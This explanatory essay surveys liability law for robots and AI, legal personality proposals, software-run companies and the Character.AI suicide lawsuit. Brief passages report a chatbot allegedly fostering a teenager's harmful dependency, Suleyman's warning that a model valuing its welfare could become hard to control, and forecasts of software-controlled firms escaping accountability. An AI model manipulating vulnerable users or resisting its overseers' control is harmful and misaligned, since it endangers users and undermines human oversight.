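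The Parliament then changed its mind about the central point. In a resolution passed by 626 votes to 25 in October 2020, it stated that harm from AI is nearly always the result of somebody building, deploying or interfering with the system. It accepted that tracing a harmful act to a specific human decision might be impossible, but noted that the law can instead hold liable the people who create or control the risk. Critics could have made much the same objection to recital AF in 2017. The Parliament saw no need for a complete revision of liability law, but it wanted operators of high-risk AI to be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and to carry compulsory insurance.

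The Commission published two proposals on 28 September 2022. One was a new product liability directive, whose original text is in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022). The other, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims in which victims had to prove fault, and it contained no strict liability. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's behaviour, a court would have presumed that the breach caused that behaviour. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

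In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member steering the proposal through the Parliament, objected. Victims of physical accidents lost relatively little from the withdrawal, because the new product liability rules help them more. The withdrawal most affects people with other kinds of loss, such as a job applicant whom a biased program rejects. They cannot claim under the product rules for discrimination or purely financial loss alone, so they still depend on discrimination law, data protection law and each country's ordinary rules on fault.

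### The new Product Liability Directive

The surviving proposal became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their laws into line. The original text covered only products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continued to apply to earlier products, so neither covered products launched on the day itself. The EU fixed this in May 2026, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original wording.

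Victims still have to prove a defect under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Its most important change for robots is that software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or in the cloud. According to the preamble, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

EU legislators also answered the argument about unpredictable robots. A court must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software under its control or its failure to supply a safety update.

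The new EU rules also address Calo's puzzle about a home robot running somebody else's app. A manufacturer does not consent to outside software merely by making it possible to install, and the company that sells a defective app is liable as a manufacturer in its own right. If the robot's manufacturer approved the app, the victim can sue both. Programmers who give software away outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its robot can still be liable. For unapproved apps, this is fairly close to the protection Calo wanted for hardware companies, although a court could still find the robot itself defective if it worked badly with outside software that people could be expected to use.

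A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though the relevant period now includes the time when the product remained under the manufacturer's control. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. Manufacturers of learning robots will presumably rely on it, and courts will have to decide how it fits with the statement about unexpected behaviour. The defence looks weak against a complaint that a company released a machine whose behaviour everyone knew was hard to predict.

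### How an injured visitor would prove her claim

Suppose a couple in Lyon buy a newly launched home robot that carries laundry in March 2027. The manufacturer is based outside the EU, sends the robot regular software updates, and designed it to learn the layout of the house. In November, the robot turns abruptly at the top of the stairs and knocks a visitor, Claire, down them. She breaks her hip, and her losses come to €50,000.

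Claire can sue the manufacturer and, because it is outside the EU, the importer. She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her medical records and the couple's account of the fall should suffice. The company must then disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs and reports of similar accidents, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the company to present this evidence in a form Claire can understand.

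If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes this if the robot violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned during normal use. A robot without a legally required logging system would violate such a rule, so a company gains nothing by leaving the system out.

The case is harder if the company hands over everything and nobody can understand it. The logs show that the robot turned, but not why. Claire can then argue, without having to explain how the AI works, that technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect. If the judge agrees, Claire needs to show only that a defect is likely.

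Claire's expert finds that the robot made eleven abrupt turns near the stairs in the month after an October update and none in the seven months before. Given this evidence, the judge thinks a defect is about 65% likely, although the directive sets no percentage and judges rarely name one. Claire might well lose under the ordinary standard of many European courts, which often requires a high degree of probability. Under the new rules, the judge presumes that the robot was defective. The judge also presumes that the defect caused the fall, because a fall is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes.

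The company can try to rebut both presumptions, for example by showing that the robot turned to avoid a child, as a safe robot should. Without such evidence, it has to pay. If the couple had left a box on the landing and this contributed to the fall, the company would still owe Claire the full €50,000. It could reduce the award only by showing that she was at fault herself. If she had been walking backwards to film the robot and the court put her share of the fault at 20%, she would receive €40,000.

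The rule about other people's fault would have made a large difference in the Benavides case. Tesla owed 33% of the compensation because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to the driver. Under the European rule, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the bystanders all of the compensation and could then try to recover some of it from the driver. However, European courts generally award much less and rarely grant punitive damages.

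Whether the new rules work will depend on how readily judges accept that proof is "excessively" difficult, and it will take years to find out. Robots put on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, and victims have ten years to sue, so courts could receive claims under the old rules until 2036.

### Has a court ever failed to find anyone liable?

As of early December 2026, there was no well-known case in Europe or the United States in which a court found that a robot had injured someone but rejected the victim's claim because the robot's autonomy made it impossible to say who was responsible. In the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases, the victims or their families knew which company to pursue.

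Cases about software have had similar outcomes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled on a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline appeared to argue that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

In recital AG, the Parliament made a separate forecast about contracts, writing that machines designed to choose their counterparts and conclude contracts "make the traditional rules inapplicable". Singapore's highest court heard a similar case in 2020, after a currency exchange cancelled trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges applied the ordinary law of mistake and asked what the programmer had known when writing the software. The traditional rules were plainly applicable to these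 programs, which followed fixed instructions, although a system that learns might be harder to deal with.

The absence of failed cases is weaker evidence than it looks. An injured person whose lawyer advises that proving a defect would cost more than the claim is worth never gets a judgment, and there are no statistics on such people. Settlements also hide how strong the evidence was, and European public spaces still have few autonomous robots. But the victims in these situations would mostly have trouble with proof, whereas recital AF was about the impossibility of identifying who must pay.

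California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to AI inside robots as well as to standalone software.

This is a much smaller change than the European one. A plaintiff in California must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability, and the company may still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. If Claire's accident had happened in Los Angeles, the manufacturer could not use "the robot decided to turn" as a defense, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have anticipated the turn, which would have much the same effect in a negligence case. The law would not give her a presumption of a defect. The statute stops defendants from arguing that there is a responsibility gap,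 but the European rules on evidence help more when a victim cannot explain what went wrong inside the machine.

The conditional forecast in recital AF failed. Its condition was met under the Parliament's own definition, even if no robot is autonomous in some stronger sense. Recital AA describes autonomy as purely technological and a matter of degree, and a driverless taxi makes decisions and carries them out without anyone steering it. Companies have had to answer for those decisions under ordinary law. The forecast about contracts also failed.

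The Parliament made a more modest claim in recital AI, that the existing framework would not be enough for robots that learn, and it was partly right. EU legislators replaced the 1985 directive partly because technical complexity made defects hard to prove, and they wrote specific provisions for products that learn. This shows that lawmakers came to share the Parliament's concern, though the Parliament was itself one of the legislators. No court had yet shown that the old directive would have left the victim of a learning robot without compensation.

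## Legal personality for robots

The 2017 resolution suggested that a robot might one day pay for the damage it caused as an "electronic person". This idea attracted far more attention than the rest of the resolution, and newspapers often greatly exaggerated it by describing it as a plan to give robots rights.

### What paragraph 59(f) asked for

In paragraph 59 of its resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions, and listed six. Five were about insurance, compensation funds and the register of robots. The sixth was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. Under this option, the most advanced autonomous robots, if not others, would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It added that electronic personality might also apply where robots make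 autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

The Parliament recommended studying the option of electronic persons, but it set no date and did not mention rights. In paragraph 56 it wrote that for now responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The annex, which sets out what the requested law should contain on liability, includes insurance and a fund but not electronic persons.

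The Parliament never explained how an electronic person would pay. Suppose every delivery robot has its own fund of €100,000 and victims can claim only from the robot. The fund fully covers a pedestrian with a broken wrist and losses of €15,000. But a pedestrian with a brain injury and losses of €2 million gets only 5% of that, and the company that sent the robot out doesn't have to pay the other €1.9 million. If she can also sue the company, she gets full compensation, but then the robot's legal personality adds nothing that compulsory insurance would not provide.

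The Parliament had ruled out the harsher version of legal personality when it rejected lower compensation for injuries that robots cause. Making a robot an electronic person would therefore have been of little use in injury cases, except perhaps to give the victim a single defendant when many companies had contributed to the robot. Britain gave victims of self-driving cars a similar benefit by making the insurer pay first.

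### Convenience, moral status and social relations

Lawyers and philosophers had been arguing about personality for machines since long before 2017, on three quite different grounds.

Companies are legal persons because it is convenient. Signing a contract with one company is easier than signing with each of its 40,000 shareholders, and treating the company as a legal person doesn't require anyone to believe that it thinks. In March 2017, a month after the European vote, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person on partly similar grounds, and two human guardians act for it.

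Lawrence Solum's 1992 article "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" starts with the question of whether a program could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. One objection is that a program has nothing to pay with if it breaches its duties. Solum answered that it could carry insurance. Another objection is that a trustee sometimes has to use judgment in a situation nobody planned for. Solum thought that whether a program could do this depended on how good programs became.

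Samir Chopra and Laurence White took the practical approach in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They were mainly interested in contracts, and asked who has agreed to a deal when a shopping program accepts one that neither its user nor its programmer foresaw. They applied the law of agency, under which an employer is bound by what an agent does within the agent's authority. In their view, a program could be an agent in this sense without being a legal person. They considered it legally possible to make a program a person as well, and thought that whether to do so should be decided on practical grounds. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo pointed to a Roman precedent, the *peculium*, a sum of money that a slave traded with and that usually limited the master's losses. The €100,000 fund in the example works in the same way.

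**Moral status** is a reason to protect something for its own sake. In the second half of his article, Solum imagined an AI that claims a constitutional right not to be owned. He considered objections that it might lack something, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or free will, and found none of them decisive in advance. He thought people would settle the question through the experience of living with machines that behaved as if they had minds.

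People now live with AI systems but still disagree about whether they have moral status. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes the model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In October 2026 the company announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. He later called work to protect models' welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters would be very hard to control.

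Neither position is good evidence about whether Claude has experiences, because Anthropic is acting on a possibility and Suleyman is warning about the consequences of a belief that could be true even if it is dangerous. The dispute shows that the moral question has become a practical one for large companies. It has not affected the law so far. A company that bans cruelty in its terms of use can close a customer's account, but the ban gives the model no right to sue.

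In *Robot Rights* (2018), David Gunkel, a philosopher of communication, defended **social relations** as the ground for moral standing. He thinks people mostly respond to a thing first and then look for properties that justify their response, instead of following the usual procedure of finding out what it is (for example, whether it can feel pain) and then deciding how to treat it. Robots' moral standing would then depend on the part they play in people's lives, not on an inner fact that nobody can check. Gunkel was more interested in making people ask the question of robot rights than in any particular statute. The weakness of his approach is that a company can design a robot to be lovable, while the people who most need legal protection are those whom nobody loves.

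The three grounds also lead to different rights. A robot that is a person for convenience needs to own property and appear in court, but its owner could still scrap it. If a robot had moral status, it would need protection from being scrapped but might not need to own property. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales noted that different categories of legal persons can hold different rights, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. Much of the public dispute over electronic persons came from people who assumed that a legal "person" must have the full set of rights.

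### The opponents

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the main academic reply, "Of, for, and by the people", in 2017. They accepted that legislators could make robots legal persons, since legal personality is a tool that legislators can use as they like, but argued that doing so would cause harm. People would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and a robot that violated somebody's rights would be unaccountable, because it might have no money and could not be punished in any way that mattered to it.

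Other artificial persons have posed the same danger. The International Tin Council, an organisation that governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors tried to recover its debts from the governments, but in 1989 Britain's highest court held that they could not.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against paragraph 59(f). They wrote that the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and they examined three possible models for an electronic person. They argued that an electronic person modelled on a human being would have a claim to human rights such as dignity or pay. One modelled on a company would need humans to direct it, and one modelled on a trust would still need a human trustee as a last resort. The letter is strongest on the company model, since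 a company with human directors and shareholders already does what an electronic person would do.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) raise the problem of identifying which AI entity would be the legal person. The writers of 2017 could mostly ignore this problem because they had robots in mind. A robot has one body, so it is fairly clear which robot hit a pedestrian. Today's AI systems run as swarms. If a thousand copies of a model work on a task and one of them commits fraud, a court would have to decide whether the defendant is the copy, the model or the whole group. Hoel and Aguirre argue that even a conscious AI of this kind would not have the right sort of consciousness for human-like rights, because it has no single enduring subject to hold them.

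The Commission never proposed electronic personality. Its expert group concluded in 2019 that devices did not need it, and the Parliament agreed in its October 2020 resolution on AI liability.

### The company with no humans in it

Some American lawyers thought the argument over new laws missed the point, because software could already get most of the benefits of legal personality through existing company law. From 2014 onwards, Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, explained how to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of American company whose owners are called members.

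1. A woman forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs how the company is run. It commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members.
4. She puts in some money and resigns.

The company is a legal person, although the program still is not. The company can own a warehouse and a fleet of robots, hire people and sue its suppliers. It has to follow the program, and no human has the power to overrule the program.

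The third step is the doubtful one. Under the model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Critics such as Matthew Scherer replied that legislators had plainly never intended a company without members, and that a judge would not accept Bayern's reading. In case they were right, Bayern had a second method, in which two LLCs each become the sole member of the other, so both have a member but no human members.

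Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, forecast in the 2018 article "Algorithmic Entities" that companies controlled by software would prosper "first and most" in crime and terrorism. The threat of prison limits the risks an ordinary criminal will take, but such a company would have nobody to arrest. LoPucki also thought governments would find it nearly impossible to stop these companies. American states do not know who controls most of the companies they register, they compete for registration fees, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another.

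As of early December 2026, nobody was publicly known to have used Bayern's method to put software in sole control of a company. This is limited evidence that nobody has done so, because, as LoPucki pointed out, a company without members would look like any other shell company in the registers. But the method does face practical obstacles. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it. A program could keep its money in cryptocurrency instead, but it would still have trouble renting a warehouse.

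Officials in Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, have given two slightly different accounts of the law. Government Technology reports that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the rules. This does not fully address Bayern's scenario, in which a human founds the company and later leaves. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by John Nay, arguing that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. No court has ruled on the question.

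Software has started running businesses without legal personality. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff of a small shop in San Francisco, which opened as an experiment in April 2026. Luna can do this because a company's owners may take advice from anyone or anything. They need an unusual company structure only if they want to leave the company with no owners.

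### Sophia becomes a citizen

On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Many later articles cite this as the first time a country gave a robot legal personality.

A reasonable test of such an announcement is whether it lets anyone do something in court that they could not do before. Saudi Arabia published no decree or other text setting out Sophia's rights or duties. Hanson Robotics continued to own the robot, transport it to conferences and switch it off. If Sophia had been a citizen in the ordinary sense, the company would have owned a Saudi national. Nobody is known to have raised this in a Saudi court or to have sued Sophia. Critics instead pointed out that Sophia appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian, at a time when Saudi women needed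 a guardian's permission to travel abroad.

Albania provided a similar example in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a citizen with a complaint about a tender can still hold a human accountable.

### An inventor, an artist and a chatbot

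Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking courts to recognise his software as a creator. He applied for patents on a food container and an emergency light and listed his system, DABUS, as the inventor of both.

US courts refused in 2022 to accept the AI system DABUS as an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court did the same in December 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a full bench reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office does not examine applications in substance, so the grant is weak evidence that South African law accepts an AI as an inventor.

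Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that another of his systems had made. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright law requires a human author. The US Supreme Court declined to hear either of his American cases.

The judges in these cases were interpreting the words "inventor" and "author" in particular statutes, though their rulings are often listed as decisions against AI personality. Under the American and British patent statutes, an inventor must be a human being. A company therefore cannot be an inventor, even though it is a legal person and can own the patent. Thaler would still lose if a legislature gave DABUS the same status as a company. Copyright law is a little different, because an American employer counts as the author of what its staff create at work, but a human still has to create the work.

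The dispute over wrong advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave on bereavement fares is more relevant to liability, because the airline's defence came close to claiming that the chatbot had legal personality. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded the passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$650 in damages.

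Legal personality for the chatbot might not have helped the airline. Human employees are legal persons, and an airline is still responsible for what they tell customers at the check-in desk. Chopra and White's use of agency law leads to the same result. For a company to escape liability, legislators would have to make the machine a legal person and also excuse those who deployed it.

### The state bans

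American legislators have done much more to deny AI legal personality than to grant it. Idaho's 2022 law, printed in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". As the list suggests, the law's supporters were at least as worried about rivers and animals as about robots. North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), and Utah in 2024.

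Tennessee appears to be the fourth state with such a law. The Regulatory Review still listed its bill as pending in June 2026, but AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in April. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also counts it among the laws that have passed, and finds that legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", and mentioned people who were trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

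The Regulatory Review exaggerates when it objects that such laws permanently close the question of AI personhood, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes the better criticism that some of the bills also declare AI incapable of consciousness, which is a scientific and philosophical question that a vote cannot answer.

The bans would probably not stop Bayern's company, because in his scheme the LLC is the legal person and the program only controls it. The Idaho law also expressly preserves the status of companies that the state recognised before July 2022. A bill announced in Kentucky in September 2026 also has a more practical provision, which would prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

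### Delaware's AI company

No country or American state had given a robot or an AI system legal personality by early December 2026. The closest proposal is a draft bill from June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which nobody had introduced by 19 November. It would create an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent. The company would be the legal person, as in Bayern's scheme. A committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would decide who may form one, and the trial would end after 30 months.

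The draft would close the loophole Bayern described for these companies. An AIC must have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business. It dissolves if it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot be the member of another, which rules out the simplest form of mutual ownership. However, the member can be an ordinary LLC, so the strength of the restriction depends on the rules about who must own that LLC.

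Delaware's draft also addressed how to prove what a machine knew or intended, a problem that had worried lawyers for decades. It would presume that an AI agent intends its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. It would also presume that the agent and its company know whatever the agent can work out from its training. A court could start with the software, whereas the judges in the Singapore case about automated trades had looked at what the programmer knew.

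The dispute is over who pays the company's debts. The member is generally not liable for them if the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred, which requires, among other things, that its assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State will set. The member loses this protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or by letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

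Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC with $300,000 and no debts runs delivery robots. One of them injures a cyclist, whose losses come to $2 million. If the member's protection from liability holds, the cyclist recovers 15% of her losses. But another clause requires the member to keep adding capital so that the company stays adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this would force the member to put in another $1.8 million, enough to pay the cyclist in full and leave the $100,000 minimum. The protection would then seem to have little value. The cyclist could also argue that $300,000 was never enough capital for a business whose robots could injure people. Whether the AIC would be a liability shield or an unusually strict form of company depends largely on how judges would read these clauses together.

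Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would only drive autonomous businesses offshore, whereas a legal form would give victims a definite entity to sue. Both have a stake in the plan, since one would run the scheme and the other founded the company building it (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). Delaware also earns more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan and warned that owners and investors might escape liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection too generous. Quinn adds that the public would have no right to see many of the records companies give the regulators, which would make abuse harder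 for outsiders to detect.

Argentina is considering something similar. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a category of company for AI-run businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these "non-human corporations" would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. In September, experts warned that the bill would turn Argentina into a laboratory of "artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). That warning seems too strong if the unlimited liability clause survives, since the shareholders of an ordinary company risk only what they invested.

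### England reopens the question

The Law Commission of England and Wales, an official body that recommends changes in the law, returned to the Parliament's original reasoning in its 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It was concerned about cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm an AI system causes, and it named legal personality for some AI systems as a possible, "perhaps radical", response. It doubted that any existing system was advanced enough, but it thought AI was developing fast enough to ask whether the discussion should start now, according to the extracts in Legal Cheek (2025).

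The paper contains no recommendation. The Law Commission's chair, Sir Peter Fraser, said its purpose was to raise awareness and encourage discussion. The Commission was more careful than the Parliament because it treated the gap in liability as a possibility rather than a certainty. But the Commission still has to answer the objection that defeated paragraph 59(f), that somebody other than the machine has to supply the money.

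### Scoring adoption, abuse and irrelevance

The Parliament recommended that the Commission consider electronic personality. The Commission's experts did so and rejected it, and it was not adopted. LoPucki gave no date for his forecast that states would compete for the business of software-controlled companies, so it could still come true. Delaware's plan makes the forecast look more plausible than it did in 2018, including the parts about fees and fear of offshore rivals. But Delaware proposes to require every such company to have an owner, and LoPucki was worried about companies without one.

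The verdict on the forecasts of abuse is "condition not met." Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expected people to use robots to avoid liability if robots became legal persons, but no robot has become one. LoPucki's forecast of criminal companies requires software to have sole control of a company, and there is no known example of that. The motive that both articles assumed is real, though. In a dispute over a few hundred dollars, Air Canada, on the tribunal's reading, tried to shift responsibility to its chatbot, which was not a legal person.

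The open letter's prediction that the law could compensate victims without making robots electronic persons has held so far. No known victim has gone without compensation because the robot was not a person, and the EU improved victims' chances by changing the rules on defective products instead. The broader prediction that legislators could safely ignore electronic personality as a fantasy was wrong. By 2026, legislators in a dozen American states had proposed laws denying AI personhood or consciousness, while Delaware and Argentina were drafting company law for AI managers. Few of these measures have much to do with robots, since the bans and the new company forms apply to software with or without a body.

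## Emotional attachment to robots and the harm from chatbots

One reason legislators gave for banning AI personhood was that people were trying to marry AI companions. Robot ethicists had expected such attachments since the early 2010s, and many thought people would be deceived or exploited as a result. They were mostly thinking of physical robots, such as nurses, pets and sexual partners. People did become attached to machines, and by 2026 bereaved families and state attorneys general were suing over the consequences, but these cases involved chatbots.

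### What the ethicists and lawyers expected

In 2010 the computer scientists Noel and Amanda Sharkey published one paper on robot nannies and another on robots that look after old people. They thought a robot could do harm by replacing human carers and companions, and by deceiving the person it looks after. A son who knows that a robot keeps his mother company may visit her less. If the robot seems fond of her, she is being misled, because it feels nothing. The Sharkeys feared that small children left mainly with robots might not learn to form normal attachments. These forecasts depended on families and nursing homes handing over much of the care to robots.

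Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, argued at the first We Robot conference in 2012 that legislators should consider protecting social robots from abuse, much as they protect animals. Her reasons concerned people, since someone who gets used to kicking a robot dog may become rougher with real dogs, and watching the abuse may distress others.

In September 2015 the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson and the computer scientist Erik Billing launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots. They predicted that the robots would encourage men to treat women and children as objects and would weaken people's empathy.

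Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) made the broadest claim. It said that robots have a "social valence", meaning that people respond to them as if they were living agents, "to a greater degree than perhaps any technology in history". Calo expected this to cause trouble for courts. For example, American law does not compensate people for injuries they suffer while rescuing their possessions, and he asked whether that would still be fair to owners who had formed deep and predictable attachments to a machine. He believed the law would need a new category between person and object.

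In paragraph 3 of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked for "special attention" to emotional connections between humans and robots, particularly among children, the elderly and people with disabilities. It warned that attachment could have a serious emotional or physical impact, but did not say when this might happen.

### The experiments behind social valence

Calo relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues with a humanoid robot called Robovie. In one, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with the robot. An experimenter then interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet while it objected that it was afraid of the dark. Most of the children thought Robovie had feelings, and 54% thought it was wrong to put it in the closet. In another experiment, Robovie wrongly told 40 students that they had failed to win a $20 prize. About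 65% of them held the robot at least partly to blame. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a human, but more than they would have blamed a vending machine.

Evidence also came from outside the laboratory. Calo cites an account of a bomb-disposal soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. The rescue may not show attachment, since a soldier might also run that far for an expensive piece of equipment.

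None of this proves that people bond only with machines that have bodies. Kahn's team controlled Robovie from another room, so the children were responding to a robot with a human's conversational skill. One of Calo's main sources, the 1996 book *The Media Equation* by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, reported that people were polite even to desktop computers. They rated a program more highly when they gave the rating on the computer that had run it than when they used a different one. Thirty years earlier, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, his simple text program.

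Still, it was reasonable to expect robots to have the stronger effect. Jamy Li's 2015 review of 33 experiments found that people generally liked robots more, and were more persuaded by them, when the robots were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. But the experiments compared robots with screen characters of similar ability, so they didn't test what would happen if the screen character conversed fluently, was free and was available all night, while the robot stayed clumsy and expensive.

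### Few robots arrived

SoftBank's Pepper, probably the best-known companion robot of the decade, sold poorly. The company made about 27,000 and stopped production in 2020. Japan's government had spent heavily on care robots, but according to the anthropologist James Wright, only about 10% of the more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions surveyed in 2019 had introduced any.

Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia, did better. An Australian trial with 415 nursing-home residents compared it with usual care and with the same seal switched off. The working seal held residents' attention better than the switched-off one, but the two were about equally good on most other measures. This slightly eases the concern about deception, since much of the benefit seems to come from having something soft to hold.

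Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot would give old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and using the toilet, before 2028. In mid-2026 he counted this forecast as correct, although its date had not yet arrived. He added that he had been far too optimistic about research funding, and that many people now aged 40 to 65 will have nobody to look after them. On the same list, he gave 2025 as the date for the deployment of conversational agents that keep track of long-term context. He expected these agents to arrive before robots that could provide physical care, and they did.

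Nobody has a reliable count of sex robots. The most publicised model, Harmony, was a talking head that its Californian manufacturer attached to a doll with a motionless body.

The few people who owned social robots often became fond of them. Japanese owners have held temple funerals for Sony's robot dog Aibo since about 2015. In 2019, owners of Jibo, a talking tabletop robot, mourned when it announced that its servers would soon be shut down. The situation was harder for parents in December 2024, when the company behind Moxie, an $800 robot friend for children, ran out of money and warned that the robots would stop working. These cases support the forecast that people would bond with robots. The harm was mostly grief over a cancelled service, which the ethicists had discussed much less than deception or neglect.

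### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people chat with characters simulated by a large language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became dependent on it and fell in love with a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and licensed their technology.

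On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She addressed three important defences in her order, which Garcia (2025) gave in full to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*.

The companies argued first that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Florida's highest court follows a standard legal text whose examples of products are tangible, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judges elsewhere had refused to treat the ideas in video games as products, even when families blamed a game for a killing. Conway let Garcia use product liability to sue over design choices, such as failing to check users' ages or programming characters to stammer like humans and show an ellipsis while they "typed", but not over "ideas or expressions within the app".

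The company's second defence was free speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She doubted that a human had chosen to express anything when a language model produced the words.

Finally, the companies denied that they owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, people generally have no duty to prevent a suicide unless they have custody of the person. But anyone who creates a foreseeable risk has to take precautions against it, and Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that rule. One allegation she cited to support foreseeability concerned social valence. Google employees had allegedly warned, before the founders left, that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text.

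Conway had to assume the complaint was true, so she did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death, and no court ever did. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the terms were undisclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News.

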